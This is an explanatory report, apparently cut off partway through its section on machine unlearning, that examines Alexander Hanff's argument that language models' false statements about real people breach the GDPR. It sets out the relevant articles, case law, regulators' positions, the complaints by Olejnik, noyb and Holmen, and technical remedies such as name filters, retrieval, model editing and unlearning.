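# Alexander Hanff's argument that language models' false statements about real people breach the GDPR

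## What does Hanff argue, and which rules does the argument rely on?

Alexander Hanff is a privacy consultant who writes the blog That Privacy Guy. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in November 2022, falsely reported that he was dead. Hanff argues that when any language model produces a false statement about a real, identifiable person, the company that built the model is processing that person's data and must meet the duties of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and covers nearly everything an organisation can do with information about living people, from collecting it to deleting it.

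Hanff was a computer scientist before he moved into policy work in 2008, according to *Alexander Hanff, CIPP/E, CIPT, FIP*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). He spent three years at the British campaign group Privacy International and later set up a consultancy in Sweden. In *About Alexander Hanff*, he says that he "literally helped create" EU privacy law, and the IAPP profile credits him with direct involvement in developing the GDPR. His early campaigning concerned Phorm, an advertising system that the telecoms company BT secretly tested on tens of thousands of its customers. The European Commission opened proceedings against the United Kingdom over the affair in April 2009, at Hanff's request according to his site, That Privacy Guy. He is not hostile to language models as such. In a post on the site, he describes running 27 AI agents, mostly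 on his own hardware, and using Anthropic's Claude for code and security reviews.

Hanff seems to have published little on language models and the GDPR apart from a 2023 article for The Register. In late November 2026, the list of posts alongside That Privacy Guy's *GTA 6, player profiling and the law* had no entry on the false report of his death or on the accuracy of what models say about people. The other sources are two magazine interviews from early 2023 and a blog post from June 2026, which together cover only parts of the argument.

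### How a model produces a fluent falsehood

A language model generates text by predicting which word, or piece of a word, comes next. In training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until it becomes good at this across an enormous body of text. Asked about a named person, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, stresses that the answer does not come from a searchable database. For a head of state, the most likely continuation is usually true because thousands of pages repeat it. For someone with a thinner public record, the model may reproduce the form of a biography far better than the facts. It may write "died in" about a living person, for example, because the phrase is common in biographies. Once a false detail is in the text, the model predicts the rest from it,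 so later sentences tend to fit the error. This basic procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which helps, but a generated summary can still contain claims that are not in its sources. A false statement that a model generates and presents as fact is usually called a hallucination or, more plainly, a fabrication.

### The steps of the argument

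Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The false statement relates to an identifiable person, so it is personal data.
2. Generating the statement is processing.
3. The developer is the controller of that processing.
4. The statement is inaccurate.
5. The person may therefore demand its correction or erasure.
6. Training the model on text scraped from the web also needed a lawful basis.
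7. A developer that cannot meet these duties is in breach of the GDPR.

Of these points, only the one about training is well documented in Hanff's own words outside The Register. He has made a similar point about the developer's responsibility, but on different legal grounds. The other points have to come from the text of the law and from other people who make the same argument.

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, whom the law calls the data subject. A full name and a profession will usually identify someone. The GDPR does not cover the dead, but a living person remains protected even if a chatbot says they have died. Lawyers still dispute how far the definition applies to language models. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025)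 takes a broad view, under which the GDPR can still apply to the system after training, while Hamburg's data protection authority holds that a model as such stores no personal data.

Article 4(2) defines processing as any operation on personal data, and gives examples including collection, storage, use and disclosure. Generating a sentence is not on the list, but the list is open-ended, and a chatbot that shows a user a sentence about a named person at least appears to disclose something. If the sentence is personal data, it is hard to deny that generating and displaying it is processing.

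Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, which Article 4(7) defines as whoever determines, alone or with others, the purposes and means of processing personal data. A developer such as OpenAI is the obvious candidate because it chooses the training data, designs the model and decides what service to offer. Another company that builds its own product on the model also makes decisions, so it may also be a controller. OpenAI has named its Irish subsidiary as controller for customers in the European Economic Area, according to ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. That designation is about customers, but a person whom ChatGPT falsely calls dead may never have opened an account.

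Hanff comes nearest to this step in That Privacy Guy's *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world* (2026). The post relies on a Munich court's decision about AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. One had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, the court held Google directly liable and granted an interim injunction on 28 May 2026 (Hanff gives the date as 12 June). The judges reasoned that a summary which evaluates results and restates them in its own words is a new statement by the operator, and rejected the defence that users could check the links themselves, according to DW. Hanff argues that a chatbot's answer, which consists of whole paragraphs of original wording, is even more plainly the company's own speech.

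He may well be right about that, but that alone does not establish a breach of the GDPR. The injunction protected a publishing business, whereas the GDPR protects natural persons. The ruling is also provisional, and Hanff notes that Google is appealing and that the case concerned search summaries. The ruling does weaken the excuse that the machine produced the words and the company had nothing to do with them, but whether the company is a controller is a separate question with its own test. The other law Hanff invokes in the post, the Digital Services Act, requires very large search engines to assess the risks they create for society. It does not help determine whether the company is a controller either.

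The GDPR's accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d), requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purposes of the processing. Dennis Hillemann, a partner at the law firm Fieldfisher, applied this to ChatGPT in an article in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DataPrivacyWeek* series in early 2023. Hillemann worried that a model trained on inaccurate data about someone will give flawed answers about them, and that this breaches a duty to verify information before processing it. That duty is stricter than the wording of Article 5(1)(d), which asks for reasonable steps.

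The magazine reports that Hanff agreed. But the example he gave was privacy policies drafted by ChatGPT that were wrong because so much of the advice online is wrong. A bad privacy policy can mislead a firm's customers without making a false statement about any of them. So the interview shows that Hanff was concerned about inaccurate output in general, which isn't enough to credit him with the accuracy step.

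Others explicitly treat models' false statements about people as a problem of personal data accuracy. In *AI hallucinations*, noyb, the Austrian privacy group founded by the activist Max Schrems, argues that personal data must be accurate and that a small disclaimer about possible mistakes does not remedy a false statement. In *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, Magnussen and Böhme (2026) call these errors "personal data accuracy failures" and link them to legal principles.

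**Correction and erasure.** Under Article 16, the right to rectification, people can have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. Article 17, the right to erasure, applies only on listed grounds, such as that the controller no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. Inaccuracy is not one of those grounds, although the accuracy principle includes erasure as one way to deal with false data. The controller normally has one month to respond to a request and can extend that by two months for complex cases (Article 12(3)).

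The source for this point is again the lawyer Hillemann, who said in a companion piece in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DataPrivacyWeek* series that companies like OpenAI should offer users a right to rectify inaccurate data. Hillemann could not tell from OpenAI's privacy notices whether the company offered one.

**Training on scraped data.** Hanff said, "If OpenAI obtained its training data through trawling the internet, it’s unlawful." He told Infosecurity Magazine that OpenAI should fully disclose how it had collected the data. He argued first that scraping, the automated copying of web pages, breaks a contract when a website's terms and conditions forbid it, as many do. He also cited people's rights under the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. As a precedent, he pointed to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that several regulators had fined for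 scraping. Kohei Kurihara, who heads the Privacy by Design Lab, thought the comparison imperfect because Clearview had specifically targeted biometric data and used them for law enforcement.

The contractual reason does little to support a GDPR argument, because a site's terms bind the scraper and the site, and the person named on the page is usually not a party to them. The GDPR requires processing to have a lawful basis, meaning one of the six grounds in Article 6: consent, a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. The last ground requires weighing the controller's interest against the rights of the people concerned. It matters most for scraped text because nobody asked those people for consent.

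In the companion interview, Hanff discussed legitimate interests in relation to a clause in OpenAI's privacy policy that let it share its users' information with third parties. He said it was the only basis OpenAI could claim and that the company would lose. Sharing users' data and training on public web pages are different operations, with different interests on each side, so his remark does not automatically apply to training.

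The training step is also independent of the five before it. A developer could have a lawful basis for using every page of its training data, and the model could still generate a false report of someone's death. A model trained unlawfully might never generate a false statement about anyone. Article 17 connects the two arguments, because unlawful processing is one of its grounds for erasure.

These are the rules in force in late 2026. A pending package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, would change some of what EU law permits when training AI models. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) covers this subject.

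The last step in Hanff's argument is that technical difficulty does not excuse a company from complying with the GDPR, so failing to comply is a breach. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with the GDPR's principles and for being able to demonstrate that it does, with no exception for technology that makes compliance difficult. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* maintains that AI companies struggle to honour existing data rights because of how the models work. If so, the argument still holds the companies responsible.

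Hanff argued in a similar spirit in a 2023 interview with Infosecurity Magazine, but without citing GDPR articles. He said a dangerous AI should be taken off the market and retrained until there is a safe model for everyone, just as cars may not leave the factory without seatbelts. This is a claim about product safety, and it goes further than the legal argument requires. A developer can breach Article 16 by failing to correct one sentence, but it doesn't follow that the whole model must be withdrawn.

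### Who enforces the GDPR

Every EU country has at least one supervisory authority, a public regulator for data protection. Anyone who thinks a company has mishandled their data can complain to one (Article 77) or go to court (Article 79). When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main establishment normally takes the lead, so OpenAI's choice of Ireland matters. An authority can order a company to correct or erase data, or ban the processing (Article 58). It can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the basic principles or data subjects' rights (Article 83).

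The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings the national authorities together and is responsible for the consistent application of the GDPR. Baker Botts' *Right to Erasure in the Spotlight* describes how the board made the right to erasure the theme of its coordinated enforcement in 2025. When Hanff gave the 2023 interviews, he was a member of the board's support pool of experts, a roster of outside specialists, but this does not make his views the board's. He thought the existing regulators were not enough and wanted separate AI regulators with the technical knowledge to audit OpenAI "at a very deep level".

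### The Claude Desktop complaint

Hanff has also brought a complaint against Anthropic that is unrelated to false statements. In April 2026 he reported that Claude Desktop, its Mac application, writes a small configuration file into the folders of seven web browsers without asking the user. The file allows certain browser extensions to communicate with a helper program outside the browser's protective sandbox. That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* calls this a direct breach of Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs "spyware" on macOS* (2026) noted that other users were confirming the finding. Malwarebytes had found no official rebuttal from Anthropic by 22 April.

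The ePrivacy Directive is a separate EU law from the GDPR. Its Article 5(3) generally requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device, whether or not the information is personal data. The complaint does not depend on what Claude says about people or whether those statements are true, so Hanff could win on every point without settling anything about fabrications.

He filed the complaint with Malta's data protection commissioner on 27 April 2026. According to That Privacy Guy, the commissioner transferred it to the Irish authority on 5 May because Anthropic names an Irish company as its European controller. The commissioner reportedly added that its own ePrivacy powers covered only entities established in Malta. Hanff disputes that limit and has said he will take Malta's position to the European Commission.

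## Is a fabricated statement personal data, and does its falsity breach the accuracy principle?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about X, a living privacy consultant, and the answer includes the sentence "X died". Hanff's argument works only if that sentence is X's personal data and its falsity puts the controller in breach. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. The second depends on the chatbot's purpose and on what its developer did to prevent or remove the error.

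### Is "X died" personal data?

Information is personal data only if it relates to a person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that information, whether fact or opinion, relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, wanted access to his exam script, and the Court held that his written answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. The statement "X died" relates to X by its content alone, because it is about X.

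The sentence's falsity does not affect whether it is personal data. Nolte and colleagues point out that data need not be fully accurate to be personal. Otherwise there would be nothing to correct under the right to rectification.

X must also be identifiable. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Single Resolution Board, which handles failing EU banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that coded data can be personal data for the body that has the key but not for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone, so identifiability can depend on who has the information. The Court also held that the comments necessarily relate to the people who wrote them, because they express those people's views. X expressed no view, so the statement about X must still meet the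 *Nowak* test.

A chatbot user who has typed in X's full name and profession can identify X. It is harder to identify someone from a common name alone. Barczentewicz, in *AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism*, gives the example of a model that treats "John Smith" as male and infers a birth year from his job title. Such inferences may not be about anyone in particular. If two people share a name and only one of them has died, "X died" is true of one and false of the other, and only the rest of the conversation can show which person is meant.

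Recital 27 excludes the dead from the GDPR, but this does not affect X, who is alive. If a false report of death were enough for the exclusion to apply, a company could remove living people from the law's protection by wrongly stating that they had died.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, explains that a chatbot consists of more than a language model. Other software may first filter the user's prompt or add material from a database or a web search. The model then generates its output in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Further filters usually check the text before the user sees it.

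Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, argues that the developer, a business that builds on its model, and possibly even the user can be controllers of this processing, depending on how much influence each has over the operations that produce the output. When OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own model, it fills the first two roles, so there are fewer possible controllers.

### The objection that nothing is stored

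Not everyone accepts that data protection law should apply to fabricated statements. Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?* ridicules noyb's complaint about a wrong date of birth, which was reported in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). The Techdirt article argues that ChatGPT guesses at plausible text and does not look anything up, so "There is no data to correct." It compares the chatbot to a friend who makes up someone's birthday when asked, and says nobody would demand that the friend explain the guess and permanently memorise the right date.

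The description of the technology is broadly right, but the legal conclusion does not follow. Article 2(1) of the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data, and requires a filing system only when the processing is manual. The friend's casual remark is not covered because it is not automated processing, and the GDPR exempts purely personal activities anyway. Neither reason applies to a company that runs a chatbot for the public.

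The Hamburg Commissioner provides an even better answer because it agrees with Techdirt that the model stores no personal data. It still concludes that people who enter their own name into a chatbot and get incorrect information back can demand access, rectification and, where the conditions are met, erasure for the chatbot's input and output.

Techdirt also concedes that the complaint would make more sense against a system that retrieves data from a database before answering. Its objection therefore applies to fewer products now that web search is common in chatbots. It still raises a practical problem, because correcting one displayed answer does not stop the model from generating the same falsehood for the next user.

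### Does the model itself contain data about X?

The Hamburg authority treats the model differently, first because the model does not contain names as such. Its example is the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, typically splits the name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training produces numbers that make "ller" a likely continuation of "Mü" in some contexts, and the authority regards these as facts about language. It contrasts them with IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and examination answers, which the Court of Justice has treated as personal data and which all point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one.

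Researchers have extracted personal details from models, but the Hamburg Commissioner doubts this proves that the models store them, because a model can produce text that matches its training data by coincidence. Checking for a real match takes expertise, money and the original data, which developers rarely publish. The Court counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort, and the Commissioner thinks extraction attacks may fail both tests.

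Nolte and colleagues disagree. They cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word, and that memorisation increases as models grow or as a text recurs in the data. They argue that the format of the information is irrelevant under the GDPR. For example, a photograph of someone is personal data even though the file consists of numbers. Denmark's regulator had compared models to statistical reports, but a user can type a person's name into a model and get a biography back, which isn't possible with a statistical report.

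They also ran a small experiment on GPT-J 6B, an openly available model with six billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When asked for the last name of the US president, the model answered "Trump". They then used MEMIT, an editing method, to change the parameters so that the model answered "Macron". Its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower did not change. However, when they asked about the president in different words, the model still answered "Trump".

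This is decent evidence that a model's parameters contain retrievable information about some people. If changing certain parameters changes one fact about a person and leaves another alone, it is hard to argue that the parameters encode only general patterns of language. But the researchers deliberately chose about the most famous person available, to avoid exposing anyone obscure. They say the argument works for any personal data, but the experiment can't establish that, because a model may have memorised facts about a president and retained almost nothing about a privacy consultant.

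The EDPB took a position between these two in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that queries would produce such data, whether or not the user intended it. Regulators must assess this case by case, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Nolte and colleagues call this a very high bar and infer that most models will fail it.

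Hacker also thinks that model parameters will often be personal data, and compares them to encrypted information that a prompt can unlock. Hamburg had rejected that comparison because no key restores the training data in full. That test seems too demanding, since recovering one sentence about one person would be enough. Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright. Hacker reports that a Munich court held in late 2025 that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were reproductions, shortly after the High Court in London had found that the image generator Stable Diffusion stored no copies of works.

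*AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (Christakis, 2024) summarises Hamburg's critics as arguing that if personal data come out of a model, they must have been in it. A fabrication is weak evidence for this, because a model may output "X died" when its training data never contained that claim. If the same model reliably names X's real employer, that is much better evidence that it holds data about X. Hanff's first two steps don't depend on whether the model holds personal data, because both sides accept that the GDPR covers the output. The extent of the developer's duties does depend on it, since Hamburg holds that the accuracy principle does not apply to the model itself.

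### Accurate for what purpose?

Article 5(1)(d) judges accuracy by the purpose of the processing, so not every false sentence is a breach. Under *Nowak*, a candidate cannot use data protection law to correct wrong answers in an examination script, because the script exists to record what the candidate knew on the day, and the mistakes are part of that record. Similarly, if a user asks for a comic novel in which X dies in chapter three, "X died" is not inaccurate for that purpose.

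The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) bases its approach on this point. UK law retains the same wording, although the ICO's views do not bind EU regulators. The ICO's *Generative AI third call for evidence* says that a tool that suggests video game storylines may attach invented facts to real people, while a tool that summarises customer complaints must be accurate about the customers. The more users rely on a model for information rather than inspiration, the more accuracy should shape its design and testing.

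A general-purpose chatbot can do both jobs in one conversation, so someone has to decide which purpose counts. The ICO's *Accuracy of training data and model outputs* reports that AI developers responding to the consultation claimed that the businesses and consumers who use their models are chiefly responsible for accuracy, because they alone define the purpose. A respondent from the financial sector replied that developers remain primarily accountable for output quality.

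The developers' position is unconvincing for a consumer chatbot because its operator knows that people ask it factual questions. The ICO expects developers to put controls in place against uses for which their models are not accurate enough. When a user asks who X is and gets a biography, the purpose is to inform, and a false statement that X has died is inaccurate for that purpose.

### Are warnings enough?

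Most chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. In 2023 the EDPB set up a taskforce of national supervisory authorities on ChatGPT, and the taskforce's May 2024 report addressed such notices. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* describes the report's views as preliminary. The taskforce accepted that the purpose of training is not necessarily to provide accurate facts, but observed that users are likely to take the answers as accurate. It said that measures to help users avoid misreading the output are useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as iTnews Asia's *OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to meet EU data accuracy standards* (2024) reported.

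Christakis views the disclaimers more favourably and prefers to call them "explainers", because they teach users how the systems work. The ICO suggests several measures, including clear information about reliability, labels and confidence scores. One law firm told the ICO that if disclaimers alone were enough, developers might put fewer resources into making their models accurate.

The taskforce seems to have the stronger position. A warning may well make the user more cautious, but the statement about X is still false, and X, the person who needs protection, may never see the conversation. A label can help establish what a service is for, and a tool that clearly offers fiction has a real argument under the purpose test. But small print under text that reads like an encyclopedia entry does not make it fiction. The taskforce's report is not a binding ruling, however, and it did not find that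 every false answer is a breach.

### What counts as a reasonable step?

Barczentewicz rejects an argument made by some privacy activists. They argue that language models can produce false statements about people, that at least some of these breach the GDPR, and that a lawful model would have to make them technically impossible. Since nobody can do that, they conclude that language models are illegal. Barczentewicz objects to the demand for impossibility because neither privacy nor data protection is an absolute right. On this view, a provider breaches the GDPR only if it fails to take proportionate steps within its powers and capabilities. Such steps might include removing personal data from training text, training the model to decline questions about people who are not public figures, and filtering its answers.

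This fits the wording of Article 5(1)(d), and it limits Hanff's argument. A single false statement that "X died" proves that the data are inaccurate, but not that the developer neglected a reasonable step. To prove a breach, one would also need evidence of neglect, such as that the developer lacked a safeguard its competitors routinely use, or learned of the error and did nothing.

Barczentewicz also compares language models with search engines, which the Court of Justice treated flexibly because of their value to freedom of information. This comparison is weaker because a search engine mostly directs people to pages that someone else wrote, whereas a language model can generate the claim that X died even if nobody else has written it. Barczentewicz also asks regulators to be flexible because people use chatbots to find information, but under the ICO's approach, that kind of use calls for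 accuracy.

Christakis objects that the accuracy principle developed around databases, where an organisation can find a wrong entry and change it. A model has no such entry, and it may produce the error in one answer and not in the next. Applying the principle conventionally may therefore be "neither feasible nor appropriate". This is a good reason not to demand constant retraining or fine a company for every mistake, but it does not exempt the output from the principle, and Christakis does not claim that it does. Christakis endorses Hamburg's focus on outputs and says that providers should make every reasonable effort to remove inaccurate information about people, including public figures.

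Hacker proposes a minimum threshold of seriousness for errors, which the text of Article 5(1)(d) does not contain. A wrong date of birth in a casual answer would fall below it, but the same mistake would matter if an AI agent put it on an application for an identity card. Falsely describing someone as a child murderer would be a violation in any context. Hacker does not discuss false reports of death. They are less damaging than an accusation of murder, but an employer or a bank could easily act on one, so a false report of death is probably above the threshold when a chatbot presents it as fact.

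### How often do these errors happen?

What counts as reasonable also depends on how common the errors are and what causes them, and there is little research on either. Magnussen and Böhme searched three databases of AI incidents, noyb's complaints, and the legal and technical literature for cases in which a model had produced inaccurate personal data. They cite the false report of Hanff's death as one such case. Because they found very few cases, they added known weaknesses of language models from the technical literature and sorted the errors into eight overlapping types.

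| Type | What the model gets wrong | Example from Magnussen and Böhme |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Invents something about the person | A former student accused Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment |
| Role | Changes the person's part in a real event | Brian Hood, the whistleblower in a bribery scandal, was convicted over it |
| Relation | Changes a real connection | Mark Walters, who received a foundation's award, was its treasurer |
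| Identity | Confuses people with similar names | One Michael Jordan has another's birthplace |
| Time | Shifts dates or uses old information | Nicola Sturgeon was still first minister of Scotland in December 2024 |
| Location | Gives the wrong place | Barack Obama was born in Kenya |
| Context | Moves a statement out of its setting | Bob Marley told an interviewer that he shot a sheriff |
| Inference | Draws an unsupported conclusion | Alice is a mother, because she is a woman |

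The false statement "X died" could be an error of fact, if the model made it up, or of identity, if another person named X has died. The steps a developer could reasonably take depend on the type of error. Better name matching might prevent a confusion of identity, while an invented death calls for a model that declines to answer when its information is poor.

Magnussen and Böhme want tests to concentrate on errors that the model introduces rather than those it repeats from a bad source. That is sensible for engineering, but the GDPR's accuracy principle does not distinguish between the two. A false report of someone's death is just as inaccurate if the chatbot copied it from a website.

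None of the widely cited surveys of privacy in language models that the researchers reviewed mentions the accuracy of personal data. The surveys concentrate on leaks and attacks that expose true information. Incident databases tend to file false statements about people under misinformation instead of privacy, and the researchers call for a dedicated benchmark to measure how often models make such errors. Without one, X has no standard against which to compare a developer's error rate in a dispute. The developer must be able to demonstrate its compliance under Article 5(2), but it has little to show that its safeguards work for people like X.

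## Can a developer correct or erase a fabrication?

In April 2023, after discovering that ChatGPT was reporting him dead, Hanff asked OpenAI to erase his data from the model. According to Binns and Edwards's *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), OpenAI responded with what Hanff described as a filter on his name, which stopped ChatGPT from answering prompts that mentioned him. Hanff did not accept the filter as erasure and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with all training data containing his personal data. OpenAI does not appear to have complied.

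Developers have several options between hiding one name and destroying two models, but none guarantees that a model will never repeat a particular false statement.

### What is there to correct?

Articles 16 and 17 assume there is something to correct or delete, but as Christakis noted, a model has no database entry for a false statement. The sentence "X died" might still be in a saved conversation, a web page the chatbot retrieved or a training document, and a developer can deal with it in each of those places. But if the model made the sentence up, it may do so again the next time someone asks about X.

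Hamburg's regulator would apply the two rights only to the chatbot's input and output. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, also applies them to the model itself in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), because it considers that large language models generally contain personal data that users can extract. Developers often can't tell what a model contains about one person, so the CNIL expects them to let that person help, for example by supplying the prompts that produced the statement. It also recommends that developers test the model with their own prompts. Whether a request is proportionate depends partly on the harm, and one of the CNIL's examples is a hallucination that presents someone as dead.

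Finding everything the training data say about a person is difficult. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes how OpenAI answered someone who had complained to the Dutch regulator about an access request. OpenAI said its training data are not indexed by person. It can search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but this will not find every passage about someone. It found no instance of the complainant's address and promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs. The complainant had called OpenAI's system unsatisfactory but did not respond when the Commission asked about the outcome, so the Commission treated the case as settled. A page claiming that X had died would probably contain X's name but no email address, so a search for the address would miss it.

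Even a perfect search of the training data would not be enough. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Models in the dark* that a model may not retain what was in its training data and may generate things that were never there, so the developer has to examine the model itself. Deleting accurate pages about X could make false statements about X more likely, because the model would have fewer facts about X to learn from.

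### What happened to the people who complained?

Łukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, asked ChatGPT for his biography. One answer gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers, and another credited him with articles he had not written. On 27 March 2023 he asked OpenAI for the information it held about him and for a correction. His lawyer, Gawronski, told the Polish regulator in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (2023) that OpenAI had first treated the request as fulfilled because it had blocked ChatGPT from answering questions containing Olejnik's name. In April OpenAI wrote that it was "unable to change the information" but could prevent ChatGPT from generating his name. Olejnik called the blocking "an obvious misunderstanding" in *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity*.

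The complaint, dated August 2023, invokes the rights of access and rectification (Articles 15 and 16) and the rules on how controllers must handle requests (Article 12). It also relies on the principle of lawful, fair and transparent processing (Article 5(1)(a)) and on controllers' duty to design data protection into their systems (Article 25(1)). The regulator opened an investigation (Reuters, *Poland investigates OpenAI over privacy concerns*). In May 2025 its president expected to announce a decision on ChatGPT within weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). No decision seems to have appeared by late 2026.

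In Austria on 29 April 2024, noyb filed its complaint about an unnamed public figure's wrong date of birth. Max Schrems confirmed to Fortune that he was that figure. He wanted OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and OpenAI replied that it could not correct it but could block the data on certain prompts. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes the company's argument that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research". The complaint relies on the accuracy principle and, because OpenAI did not disclose where the date came from, the right of access. The Austrian authority tried conciliation, then concluded that it could not decide the case alone. The case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the case reached an Irish complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and was still pending late that year.

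Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Holmen contacted OpenAI and got a template reply. The group noyb filed its *Complaint* (2025) in Norway on 20 March 2025, relying on Article 5(1)(d) and not invoking Article 16 or 17. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, to restrict the processing of Holmen's data during the investigation, and to consider a fine.

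noyb had tried to keep this case out of Ireland, arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office mostly employed sales staff and had no real power over the model. The Irish authority nevertheless became the lead authority by June 2025, according to noyb, and noyb still listed the case as pending around November 2026. So people have been asking regulators since 2023 whether blocking a name is an adequate response to a request for correction, and they still don't have an answer.

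### Blocking a name

An output filter checks the model's text before it reaches the user and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Developers can also filter the prompts or use a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the software adds to every question. The system prompt could list people the model should not discuss.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT produced errors when asked to write the name "David Mayer". The New York Times article *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* reported that the names of Jonathan Turley, Brian Hood, David Faber and Jonathan Zittrain also caused errors. Turley and Hood had complained of fabrications, but Zittrain, a Harvard professor, said he had not asked OpenAI to exclude him. OpenAI said a tool had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and the company unblocked it.

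Blocking a name removes true information as well as false. Hood helped expose a bribery scandal, and a chatbot that cannot print his name cannot report his role in it. Turley found it chilling that academics could be falsely accused and then "effectively erased" after the error was discovered.

Blocking a name also affects other people who share it. In *Could the right to erasure in data protection law break AI?*, Baines notes that the words "Jon Baines" on their own are not his personal data, since they do not relate to him in particular. If he had his name blocked, another Jon Baines, who runs a travel company, would also disappear from the chatbot. This is a serious objection to blocking as a routine remedy, because protecting one person's rights would also remove someone who never made a request and may never learn about the block.

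A filter can also miss prompts it should catch. If it only looks for "Alexander Hanff", a user can still ask about the writer of That Privacy Guy. Binns and Edwards expect even sophisticated filters to block too much in some cases and too little in others, and Grasshoff and colleagues see them mainly as an emergency measure. The CNIL accepts filters when retraining would be disproportionate, provided the developer shows that they are effective and that users cannot get around them. It prefers general rules, such as software that detects personal data in the output and replaces it with pseudonyms where the service has no need to produce such data. It treats a blacklist of names as a fallback, partly because gaps in the answers can reveal who has objected. ChatGPT's error messages, for example, drew attention to the people whose names it withheld.

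### Retrieving sources before answering

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents or web pages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. The model itself does not change. If the error is in the retrieved material, correction works much as it would in any database. The CNIL notes that the person the error concerns must then approach whoever added that material to the system, who may not be the model's developer.

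Retrieval has produced the best practical result in these complaints. After OpenAI added web search, ChatGPT stopped describing Holmen as a murderer, according to noyb. This result for one question about one man does not show how often retrieval prevents errors about other people. noyb also worries that the model may still contain incorrect data about him, which could appear in an answer if the search failed or did not run.

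Binns and Edwards warn that, even with good sources, the model may still rely on what it learned in training. They cite a 2024 test in which legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated fairly often. For private individuals, the web may also contain no reliable page about them. A search that finds nothing helps only if the chatbot then says it has no information.

### Editing and fine-tuning

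Model editing can replace a false statement with a true one, so it is the closest technical equivalent to rectification. Nolte and colleagues tried it on the name of the US president. Binns and Edwards describe a method whose developers report inserting tens of thousands of facts into a model. They also report that such edits survive rewording. After an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, a question about a "famous 300m wrought-iron lattice tower" still gets the new answer. However, the edit that Nolte and colleagues made did not survive rewording.

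An edit can also reduce the model's performance on other subjects. More fundamentally, a developer can only edit a statement it knows about. Even if the developer changes the model's answer about whether X is alive, the model can still falsely state that X has a criminal conviction.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of example questions and answers. A developer could use it to make the model decline questions about people for whom it has little information. Binns and Edwards caution that training a model to avoid named people would make it much less useful for the many tasks that involve them. noyb requested an order for fine-tuning in Holmen's case, but it has said that he cannot be certain the output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model.

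### Unlearning and retraining

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of selected training data without retraining the model from scratch. Exact methods guarantee that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. One of them, SISA, trains the model in segments and saves its progress, so the developer only has to redo the segment containing the unwanted data. Approximate methods need much less computation, but they only suppress the data's influence and may leave traces.

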